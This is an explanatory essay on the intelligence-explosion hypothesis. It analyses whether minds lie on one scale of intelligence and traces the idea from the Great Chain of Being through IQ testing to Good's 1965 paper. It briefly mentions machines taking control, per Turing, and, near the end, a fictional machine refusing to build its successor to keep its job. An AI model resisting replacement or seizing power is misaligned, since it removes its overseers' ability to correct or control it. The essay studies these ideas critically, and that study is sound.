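# The intelligence explosion and the single scale of minds: origins, values and critics

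## What the picture claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation builds a more able successor, and machines come to far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, and it now figures in policy debate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances in AI into months or less, and they urge governments to prepare for one. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

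Much of the thinking about an intelligence explosion rests on a picture of minds that combines three claims. The scale claim is that all minds, including those of mice, humans and machines, have a place on one scale. The growth claim is that machines able to improve machines will climb that scale fast. The status claim is that a higher place on the scale brings power, worth or both.

None of these claims implies another. Someone can expect AI research to speed itself up without having an opinion on whether a dog and an octopus belong on a single scale of intelligence, or can believe in the scale and expect slow progress. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar division in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). On his reading, the hypothesis specifies a quantity, predicts that its growth will accelerate, and predicts a break in human history as a result. He grants for the sake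 of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion, and argues against the predicted growth.

### Dominance, ranking and quantity

The scale claim comes in three strengths, and writers on superintelligence often switch between them. Dominance, the weakest, means that one mind is at least as good as another at everything and better at something. A ranking orders every pair of minds without specifying how far apart they are. A quantity of intelligence, the strongest, is a measure on which distances or ratios are meaningful, as in "twice as intelligent".

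Suppose intelligence consisted of only two abilities, memory and planning, and a test scored each from 0 to 100. To get a single number, the tester multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

| Mind | Memory | Planning | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 62 | 48 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 54 | 56 |
| C | 95 | 80 | 89 | 86 |

If memory gets the larger weight, A leads B by 62 to 54. If planning does, B leads by 56 to 48. At equal weights they tie at 55, so which is more intelligent depends on whether memory deserves slightly more or slightly less than half the weight, and the test results cannot settle that. Mind C dominates both because it beats them under any weights, provided that none is negative, but neither A nor B dominates the other.

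The totals also depend on the choice of units. If we take the square root of every score before adding memory to planning with equal weights, the order of the three minds on each test stays the same, but B now leads A by 14.8 to 14.0 instead of tying. If we square the scores instead, A leads by 8,500 to 6,100. C has the highest total in both cases. Dominance is unaffected by any such change because it doesn't involve comparing a point of memory with a point of planning. However, it leaves many pairs unranked, and generally more of them as the list of abilities grows. For example, no human dominates a pocket calculator if the list includes arithmetic, because the calculator is better at it.

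Treating intelligence as a quantity requires more than ranking minds. Nobody disputes that C ranks above A, but the first set of weights makes C about 1.4 times as intelligent as A, and the second about 1.8 times. Neither ratio means anything unless someone can show that one set of weights, and one way of scoring each test, is the right one.

Some ideas in the picture assume more than others about how minds can be compared. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. This requires only dominance, meaning that the machine beats every human at each activity, here by a wide margin, and nobody has to add the activities up. The next step in Good's argument doesn't need a common scale either. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual activities beats everyone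 at designing machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence slightly more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" allows it to fall short in a few domains, and somebody must decide which domains are of interest and how many exceptions are too many.

A diagram that places minds along a line requires that any two minds can be ranked. If it shows a village idiot and Einstein close together, with a long empty stretch beyond them, the distances are meaningful only if intelligence is a quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence cannot grow exponentially without at least an ordered axis to grow along. A growth curve also needs a quantity, because an axis that shows only order can be stretched or squeezed at will, which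 changes the curve's shape.

The best-known formal version of the argument, in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), uses both ranking and quantity. It defines AI+ as a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a report for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objected that nobody could tell AI from AI+ or AI++ without measuring intelligence quantitatively. That seems right about AI++, which requires comparing two distances, but too strong about AI+, which requires only a ranking.

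Chalmers foresaw the worry and offered a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. The argument assumes a capacity G, such as programming ability, where more G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems with G. It also assumes that large enough gains in G always bring some gain in H, a second capacity that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. If humans can build a system with more G than they have, then G will explode, and H with it, unless something stops the builders. This version avoids placing whole minds on one scale, but it still requires a quantity, because "proportionate" compares ratios of G, and programming ability has no more obvious a unit than intelligence has.

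### Growth, and the measure of it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly to include cases in which humans still do nearly all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. The process has begun in that broad sense, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats some version of it as already operating at AI companies. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the process accelerates and carries machines far beyond human ability.

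Such a loop can increase research output without increasing intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks already automated. Several mathematical models of the explosion track only efficiency. Ord remarks that these describe a "labour explosion", in which the same computers supply ever more work of a given standard. A million copies of mind C would make a formidable workforce, but each would still score 95 and 80. Such a model can support the growth claim about research output and leave open whether any single machine has moved up the scale.

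If a sequence of machines scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a measure of intelligence in successive years, the scores grow exponentially. The base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which form a straight line. In general, if a measure A follows A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is its starting value and k its growth rate, then its natural logarithm is ln A(t) = ln A₀ + kt, which rises by the same amount every year. The machines and their dates of arrival are the same on both scales, so whether anything has "exploded" depends on which scale is used.

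Chess engines, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate when rated by Elo score. But an Elo score is, apart from some constants, the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord finds it unclear which description is better, or whether there is a fact of the matter.

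Thorstad gives an example in which measuring intelligence in proportion to hardware looks absurd. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so by this measure computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He asks defenders of the explosion to say what notion of intelligence could make that true. On a logarithmic measure, the same growth is about twenty-five doublings at a fairly even pace, which sounds quite ordinary.

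The difficulty also affects how an intelligence explosion is defined. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI building more advanced AI, faster and better each time, resulting in exponential growth in capabilities. Thorstad notes that exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. Its yearly additions get larger, but its yearly percentage growth stays the same, so it does not accelerate by that stricter standard. Most advocates have had something faster in mind. But percentage growth also depends on the scale used, since a steady percentage gain on one scale is a steady absolute gain on the logarithm of that scale.

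Chalmers concedes that for nearly any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore proposes admitting only measures that agree well enough with intuition. This relies heavily on intuition, since people have firm intuitions about whether a human is more intelligent than a mouse but few about whether the difference is ten units or ten thousand.

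The definition that Chan and colleagues use is a better remedy because it measures time, so it doesn't need a unit of intelligence. To apply it, one ranks AI systems by ability and compares the date each would have arrived at the old pace with the date it did arrive. If systems that would have taken years all arrive within months, progress has exploded in their sense, and stretching the scale of intelligence doesn't change the dates. The method does require a credible estimate of when the systems would have arrived at the old pace. If machines improve quickly at some abilities and slowly at others, each ability will also have its own pair of dates, and progress may have exploded in some but not others.

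### Two senses of "singularity"

Writers often call all this the "singularity", a word with two senses. In the historical sense, a singularity is a break in human history caused by superhuman intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word this way, and his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* made superhuman intelligence the essence of the event. In the mathematical sense, it is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time.

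The mathematical kind arises in a common model where a measure of AI capability, A, grows at a rate that depends on its present level: dA/dt = kA^r. When r = 1, growth is exponential and A is finite at every date. When r is greater than 1, A approaches infinity at a finite date. With r = 2, A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which approaches infinity as t approaches 1/(kA₀). Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to follow the curve to the end. Those who use the model expect it to fit only for a while.

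Taking logarithms turns an exponential curve into a straight line but does not remove a mathematical singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound, and does so at the same date. Other changes of scale can make a bounded score infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that consists of chess, where perfect play counts as intelligence 1 and the best program at time t has intelligence t. Its intelligence approaches 1 and nothing dramatic happens. Under the formula 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, a program at 0.9 gets 10, one at 0.99 gets 100, and the best program's score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, since a program at 0.999 plays only slightly better than one at 0.998.

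Ord gives an example from engineering. A system's average time between failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100 per cent, but a perfect success rate at some set of tasks is neither impossible nor a turning point in history. So a mathematical singularity can occur without a historical one. Conversely, machines could transform human life while every measure of their ability remained finite.

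### Power and worth

Power is the easier half of the status claim to connect with intelligence. Chan and colleagues argue that countries, firms and the different parts of a government can restrain one another only as long as none of them is far better than the others at planning and acting. Their examples of such an advantage are a decisive lead in cyber operations or targeted persuasion of the people who make key decisions. An actor needs only a large advantage in the abilities that decide the contest, not a high place on a universal scale. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that machines superhuman in all areas might not speed up technology by much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

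Even if intelligence is a quantity, power need not rise in proportion to it. Hutter suggests that in a society of nearly perfect reasoners, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives, as a split second can decide a winner-take-all race. A large advantage might also add little power. Thorstad asks why an agent several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human should have godlike powers at all, and the answer cannot come from the definition of intelligence.

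Worth is harder to derive. Chalmers observes that replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad from a human point of view, but that there is a case for calling it objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. The case depends on that condition, which he does not endorse. Anyone who accepts it also faces the problem of weights. Whether A's life or B's was worth more would depend on whether memory counted for 0.6 or 0.4, which is an odd basis for valuing a life.

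### Who disputes what

Defenders of the explosion hold that a machine able to do AI research will start a run of improvements, each making the next easier or at least no harder. They expect the run to last long enough to carry the machine far past human ability. Growth sceptics such as Thorstad answer that ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks accumulate, so the run will slow well before then. Critics of the single scale, such as Chilson and Schwitzgebel, deny that any weighting of abilities is the correct one, and expect machines to stay far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Another group holds that intelligence belongs mainly to societies, with their tools and accumulated knowledge, so a scale of single minds leaves out most of what made humans capable. Critics of the picture's values object that "intelligent" is a term of praise as well as a description, so anyone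 who ranks minds by intelligence has already begun to judge which minds should count or rule.

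## How minds came to be ranked on one scale

In the eighteenth century, most educated Europeans assumed that minds far above human minds existed, though nobody had observed one. This belief was part of the Great Chain of Being, the old idea that all beings form one continuous ladder from the lowest to God. In *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), Lovejoy traced the idea to three principles with separate origins in Greek philosophy.

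The principle of plenitude holds that everything that can exist does exist. Plato argued in the *Timaeus* that the maker of the world was good and therefore free of envy, so he withheld existence from no possible kind of thing. The principle of continuity holds that neighbouring kinds differ by the smallest possible step. Aristotle supplied the stock examples of creatures that straddle two classes: seals, bats, apes and sea animals that are rooted to the rock like plants. The principle of unilinear gradation puts every kind in a single order of excellence. Together, the principles imply that if a better mind than ours is possible, it exists and ranks above us.

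Aristotle would not have accepted all of these ideas. He denied that everything possible must exist. According to Lovejoy, he also saw that animals' differences in habitat, anatomy, senses and intelligence do not regularly correlate, so one animal may surpass another in one respect and fall short in a second. He did not attempt a single exclusive classification. His most influential ranking, in *De Anima*, is by powers of soul. Plants have only the power of nutrition, animals add sensation, and humans add reason, with "possibly another kind superior" to the human one. Each order has all the powers of the orders below it and one more, so this is a ranking by dominance and does not require weighting the powers against each other. But it sorts living things into only a few broad classes, so it cannot be used to rank a dog against an octopus.

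The Neoplatonists, Plato's followers in late antiquity, turned these partial orderings into a complete one. In the third century, Plotinus asked how there could be many forms unless some were worse and others better. Lovejoy remarks that this treats every difference of kind as a difference of excellence. The single ladder depends on that assumption, but nothing in nature requires it, since a bat can differ from a seal without being a better or worse animal.

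Humans stood low on the ladder. Writers who called man its "middle link" usually meant the point where animal life meets intellectual life, and few meant halfway up. John Locke thought that far more species exist above us than below, because we are much further from God's infinite perfection than from the lowest state of being. In 1677 William Petty, better known as an economist, supposed that some beings among the fixed stars exceed humans by more than humans exceed the vilest insect. Chalmers's definition of AI++ has the same form, with a mouse in place of the insect, and neither man had a way to measure the two distances.

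### Newton as an ape

The best-known version of this thought is in Pope's poem *An Essay on Man* (1733–34). *Epistle II* imagines superior beings who watched a mortal man discover the laws of nature and "show'd a NEWTON as we show an ape", meaning that they exhibited him as a curiosity. Pope was mocking human pride, and the joke works only if the reader already believes in beings to whom Isaac Newton would look like a clever animal.

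The essayist Soame Jenyns described a scale of minds that rises from shellfish to the dog, the monkey and the chimpanzee, and then to humans. He attributed the lowest human reason to the Khoikhoi of southern Africa and put Francis Bacon or Newton at the top. But he also wrote that human superiority over other animals, measured against the whole of existence, is as slight as the difference in climate between the two ends of his sheet of paper. Modern diagrams that set a village idiot beside Einstein have much the same layout.

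Immanuel Kant came closer still in 1755, in a book on the origin of the solar system, because he proposed a physical cause for mental rank. He argued that human thought depends on the body, and that the coarse matter of our bodies makes our ideas slow and confused. Planets further from the sun receive less heat, so he reasoned that living things there must be made of lighter, finer matter in order to move at all, and that this matter would obstruct thought less. He concluded that thinking beings become quicker, clearer and better at combining ideas in proportion to their planet's distance from the sun, and he considered this law nearly certain. He placed humans in the middle of the scale, where the dullest human would seem like a Newton to the inhabitants of Mercury or Venus, and Newton would seem like an ape to those of Jupiter or Saturn.

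Kant also inferred how fast Jupiter's inhabitants work from the length of its day. The planet turns once in about ten hours, which leaves five hours of daylight, too little for a human to get dressed, eat and finish a day's work. He concluded that its inhabitants accomplish at least as much in five hours as we do in twelve.

Kant's theory was based partly on Newton's calculations, which suggested that the outer planets consist of lighter material than the inner ones. He simply assumed that light planets have inhabitants made of light matter, and that light matter makes for good minds.

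Some of these writers' influence on one another is documented. Kant quoted Pope's lines about Newton and the ape, and Lovejoy thinks that Pope probably got most of the ideas in his first epistle from the politician and philosopher Lord Bolingbroke. Bolingbroke had already replaced the angels above us with the inhabitants of other planets. He reasoned that human intellect is so obviously imperfect that nature must have produced something better elsewhere. The only evidence that these men's ideas were passed down to present-day writers on superintelligence is resemblance. That evidence is weak, because anyone who thinks that minds come in degrees, and sees no reason for the series to stop at humans, can arrive at a being above Newton without having read Pope.

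The eighteenth-century ladder also differs from the modern picture because nobody was supposed to climb it. In *Epistle I*, Pope warns that if humans pressed upon the powers above them, the creatures below might press upon humans, and that removing any link would break the chain. Each creature had a permanent place and was needed there. Pope therefore held a strong form of the scale claim and rejected in advance anything like the growth claim.

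### Numbers for animals and for people

In the nineteenth century, the theory of evolution turned the ladder into a historical sequence, and George Romanes, a younger friend of Charles Darwin, numbered its levels. His *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883) contains a chart of fifty levels that places groups of animals beside human infants. The psychologist Robert Cook reproduces some of the levels on his website, *Animal Cognition*.

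| Level | Animals | Age of human infant | Abilities that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Apes and dogs | 15 months | Indefinite morality |
| 27 | Monkeys, cats and elephants | 12 months | Use of tools |
| 26 | Carnivores, rodents and ruminants | 10 months | Understanding of mechanisms |
| 25 | Birds | 8 months | Recognising pictures, understanding words, dreaming |

Romanes judged which abilities each group of animals had from reports of their behaviour, many of them anecdotes, rather than from measurements. He assumed that abilities appear in the same order across the animal kingdom and in the growing child, so he could give an ape, a dog and a fifteen-month-old the same number. The numbers show only order, because the step from 25 to 26 need not equal the step from 27 to 28.

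The textbook chapter *Early Comparative Psychology* traces the ranking of species on a single scale back to Aristotle and notes that Romanes, like Darwin, accepted it as common sense. Researchers who compared animals kept assuming it until about the 1930s. It fits badly with Darwin's own theory, in which species are the tips of a branching tree. The dog and ape lineages have been evolving for equally long since their last common ancestor, and a dog is not a stage on the way to an ape.

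Ranking individual people required a shift, described by Cave (2020) in *The Problem with Intelligence*, from seeing "mind" as something that every human possesses whole to seeing it as a faculty that some people have more of than others. Scientists first tried to measure this faculty by skull size. Cave credits Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, with the first systematic attempt to measure intellectual ability directly.

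Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869) sorts men into lettered grades, from A up to G above the average and from a down to g below it, with X and x for the extremes. Each grade from A to G covers an equal interval of ability. Galton calculated how many men belong in each grade using the bell-shaped curve that the statistician Adolphe Quetelet had fitted to the heights and chest measurements of soldiers. The curve puts about one man in four in grade A, one in 64 in grade D, one in 4,300 in grade F and one in 79,000 in grade G.

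Galton had two kinds of data, examination marks and reputations. In one year's mathematics examination at Cambridge, the best candidate scored more than 7,500 marks and the lowest on the honours list fewer than 300. But examiners decide how many marks each question is worth, and a harder or easier paper would have spread the same candidates differently. The equal intervals between his grades of ability therefore came from the normal curve. Because height follows that curve, Galton assumed that ability does too.

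Galton extended the scale to other animals by the same method. He supposed that dogs of grade F roughly match humans of grade f in memory and reasoning, and that dogs of grade G are far superior to humans of grade g. He had not given dogs and humans the same test. The overlap resembles the old chain described by Addison and Jenyns, in which the best of each order touch the worst of the next, but Galton presented it as a deduction from statistics. He used the same grades to compare races, and later coined the word "eugenics".

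### From a school test to the IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet had a more modest aim. Cave explains that he wanted to identify children who were so far behind that they needed special education. In 1905 he and his colleague Théodore Simon published a series of short, varied tasks for children, the first test to resemble a modern IQ test. Cave says Binet did not design it to make fine distinctions. Cave also credits the test with the idea of mental age, although the tasks were not arranged by age until a 1908 revision. An eight-year-old who could do only what most six-year-olds could do had a mental age of six.

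Binet measured how well a child did at particular tasks compared with other children. He and Simon denied that this was measurement in the strict sense, since intellectual qualities cannot be laid on top of one another as lengths can. They regarded the result as a classification that ranked children well enough for practical purposes but did not measure a quantity.

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, had meanwhile found evidence that a mixture of different tests might measure one thing. In 1904 he compared schoolchildren's performance in subjects such as classics, French, English and mathematics with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others. Spearman proposed that each score depends partly on a general factor, g, which all the tests share, and partly on a factor specific to the test.

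To put this in symbols, first rescale every test so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. A person's score on test i is then

xᵢ = aᵢg + sᵢ

where aᵢ is the test's loading, or the strength of its link with g, and sᵢ is the specific part. If the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, rᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.) The loadings follow from the correlations, because r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃ = a₁².

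Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with memory, and arithmetic correlates 0.56 with memory. The squared loading of vocabulary is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. Arithmetic then has a loading of 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and memory 0.7. This doesn't yet test the theory, since one can usually find three loadings that fit three correlations. Adding a fourth test makes a check possible. If a puzzle test correlates 0.54 with vocabulary, its loading is 0.6, and it should correlate 0.48 with arithmetic and 0.42 with memory. When the observed correlations are close to such predictions, one factor is enough to account for the pattern. The tester can then estimate a person's g with a weighted average of their scores, generally giving more weight to tests with higher loadings.

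The weights now come from the data, but they are the ones that best summarise how scores vary together in one group of people on one set of tests. They may not be the right weights for judging who is more intelligent. Rescaling the tests has also removed any natural zero, so g cannot show that one person is twice as intelligent as another. And because the calculation uses only differences between people, it does not provide a single scale for mice, humans and machines.

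Spearman came to think of g as something like mental energy, but the correlations do not require any such thing. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that the same pattern can arise without a general factor, as long as each test draws on a sample of many independent abilities and the samples overlap.

In the same year, Lewis Terman of Stanford University published the Stanford–Binet, an expanded version of Binet's test. He took the intelligence quotient, or IQ, from the German psychologist William Stern. Stern divided mental age by actual age, and Terman multiplied the result by 100, so a ten-year-old with a mental age of twelve has an IQ of 120. Cave describes how Terman and other American psychologists, many of them active in the eugenics movement, turned a tool for finding children in difficulty into a ranking of the whole population. During the First World War they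 tested 1.75 million army recruits. Terman still measured performance on a set of tasks, but he assumed that performance revealed an innate amount of intelligence.

IQ began as a ratio for children, their mental age divided by their actual age and multiplied by 100. The ratio fails for adults because average performance stops rising with age. A forty-year-old who does as well as a typical twenty-year-old would score only 50, even if he is as intelligent as most people his age. Testers therefore now score people by their standing among others of the same age, on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. On that curve, an IQ of 195 corresponds to roughly one person in eight billion. An IQ of 1,000 would have no meaning for a person or a machine, because no population is large enough to define it.

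### Computing power as a measure of minds

Robert Freitas, who wrote on space and extraterrestrial life, proposed a scale in 1984 that does not depend on a human population. His article *Xenopsychology*, in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, defined a "sentience quotient" as

SQ = log₁₀(I/M)

where I is the number of bits a brain processes per second and M is its mass in kilograms. Freitas took a human nerve cell to weigh about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and to process about 1,000 bits per second. Dividing one by the other gives 10¹³, so humans have an SQ of 13. He derived an upper limit of about 50 from quantum physics. His lower limit of −70 describes a brain as heavy as the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit.

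Unlike IQ, the sentience quotient (SQ) has a proper unit, and each extra point means ten times as many bits per second per kilogram. But it measures efficiency, so two human brains together have the same SQ as one, and so does a single nerve cell taken from either. An insect scores close to a human because its nerve cells work in much the same way. A Josephson junction, a superconducting switch, scores about 23, ten points above any human, though nobody considers it intelligent. Calling this measure a sentience quotient assumes that efficient processing implies sentience.

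The roboticist Hans Moravec instead used total computing power as the measure, in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and in later work. He began with the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought he understood best. Comparing it with computer programs that detect edges and motion in images, he estimated in 1998 that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same work. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put its computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He placed other animals on the same axis by scaling for the size of their nervous systems. One of his charts plots the computing power that a thousand dollars would buy in each year beside a column of creatures, from worms and spiders through mice and monkeys to humans. Moravec expected cheap machines to match humans in the 2020s.

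These charts used real measurements of computer prices, computer speeds and brain sizes, but Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina, and that a machine with an animal's computing power could be given that animal's abilities. He argued that programs tend to improve as researchers get faster hardware, but faster hardware does not by itself produce those programs. Ranking animals by brain size would also put elephants well above humans, because an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's.

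Moravec's list of creatures looks much like Romanes's ladder, but he based it on the size of nervous systems and may not have taken it from Romanes. Pope's chain allowed no creature to move up, whereas on Moravec's chart computers rise year by year past the worm and the mouse, and nothing marks the human level as a stopping point. Human engineers could drive this rise without machines improving themselves. Moravec's influence on later thought is documented in Bostrom's article *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which discusses his estimate from the retina alongside another, about a thousand times higher, based on the number of connections between nerve cells.

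## How the self-improving machine was conceived

On Moravec's chart, human engineers make all the improvements. The idea that machines might take over that work is older than the electronic computer, and writers took about a century to develop it. At first they imagined only that machines would overtake us. They later proposed that this could happen through machines designing their own successors.

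### Butler and Campbell

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was published. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed the animal kingdom, much as animals had followed plants. In his view, usefulness to people shaped the development of machines as natural selection shapes that of animals. Because machines were developing much faster than animals, he concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would in time become "the inferior race".

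Butler's machines do not improve one another. He noted that machines already helped to make machines, but he expected them to depend on people for their reproduction and to treat us as kindly as we treat horses and dogs. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, which is hard to take at face value because it comes soon after he imagines a union between two steam engines.

Butler recalled in a later preface that his novel *Erewhon* (1872) grew out of the letter. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the narrator translates a treatise by a scholar from an imaginary country. The scholar reasons that since consciousness once arose on a lifeless planet, some "new phase of mind" may yet arise, as different from ours as an animal's mind is from a plant's. He thinks we could not conceive what it would be like. Although people are still the ones changing the machines, he fears the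 speed of the change, not any existing machine.

By 1932, machines in fiction were designing better machines. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution*, Earth's intelligent machines cannot repel an alien invasion, so they spend a day building F-1, a machine that holds everything humans and machines have learned in six centuries. F-1 follows up a human scientist's hunch about hydrogen and builds a smaller, better machine, F-2, but burns out its own generators. F-2 considers its own type better, so it dissolves F-1 instead of repairing it, then builds another machine to take command. Campbell's machines produce two new designs in quick succession, but he gives no general reason why the improvements should continue or come faster each time.

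### Von Neumann and Turing

In lectures of 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a machine can build another more complicated than itself. Common sense suggests otherwise, because the first machine needs a full plan of the second as well as the equipment to carry it out, so the second ought to be simpler. Von Neumann thought this was true only below a certain level of complexity. Above it, automata can reproduce themselves or even "construct higher entities". In 1949 he added that the process can then become "explosive", with each automaton making others that are more complex and have greater potential than itself. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the main passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI.

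His design has three parts: a builder that constructs whatever a coded tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller that directs the other two. If the machine receives a tape that describes all three parts, the builder constructs a second machine, the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then do the same. If the tape also describes an extra device, the new machine will include it and be more complex than the machine that built it.

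This answers the objection, but somebody must still supply the description of the extra device, unless a random change in the tape produces it. A more complex automaton is also not necessarily more intelligent. The 1949 lectures were not published until 1966, so Good cannot have taken his idea from the published version.

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, said in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that once machines had begun to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He did not say that they would design better machines. His reference to Butler's *Erewhon* is one of the few documented links between the early texts. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another passage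 from the same year, in which Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought our species would feel "greatly humbled" even then.

In 1958, the year after von Neumann died, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Later writers often cite this as the origin of the historical sense of "singularity". But Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, and von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, as Vinge observed when he quoted the passage in 1993. Von Neumann had described automata that multiply explosively and a break in human history, but neither passage connects the two.

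### Good's first versions

I. J. Good was Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, where the two men talked about intelligent machines. When he introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, he cited his own 1951 book review, 1959 report and 1962 essay.

Good wrote *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) six years before his famous paper. The computer company IBM had asked him to evaluate the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple visual patterns through a network of artificial nerve cells. He argued that a good enough machine could be set to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important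 thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained how engineers might build a self-improving machine. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so Good inferred that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would reach "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than it ever had before.

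In this modern form of the scale claim, the human range is short and most of the scale lies below it. Newton again marks the top of the range, though Good mentioned neither Pope nor Kant. His evidence was how long each stage took to evolve. That is a reasonable guide to difficulty only if evolution progressed towards intelligence at a roughly constant rate, and if what was slow to evolve is also hard to engineer. Machines could multiply two numbers, which a lizard cannot do, long before anyone could build a machine that moved about like a lizard.

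Good was more doubtful in 1962 than his later readers might expect. In a note he considered whether any brain above a certain size, real or artificial, might face insuperable problems of organisation, as very large businesses and countries do. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence, such as the size of head that a body can carry. He also allowed that machines might have a ceiling and produce only uninspired work at great speed. The main hope of an explosion in science would then lie in "specially bred men and women", a proposal similar to Galton's. But Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor of the volume objected that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a very long time.

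### The 1965 paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good gave little support for this claim. He wrote that such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve problems "created by microbes and men", but he did not say which threats he had in mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat supplies his own list of the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which is plausible given that Good was writing soon after the Cuban missile crisis.

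Good's famous argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph of a 58-page monograph that is mostly about memory and meaning. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every human at all intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, he inferred that such a machine could design machines better than itself, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

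The definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any human, but not that it can improve on itself, because it may already have reached the limit of what anyone can design. Even if it can, an explosion also requires the improvements to keep coming quickly. Suppose the first machine needs one year to design a better one, the second needs two years to design the next, and the required time keeps doubling. After fifteen years, only four new machines will have appeared. Each machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but progress keeps slowing. His paper contains no argument against this possibility, so he had not shown that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

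Good addressed two other gaps. The first is that a machine able to design its replacement might refuse to do so. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, but he did not explain why it would want to.

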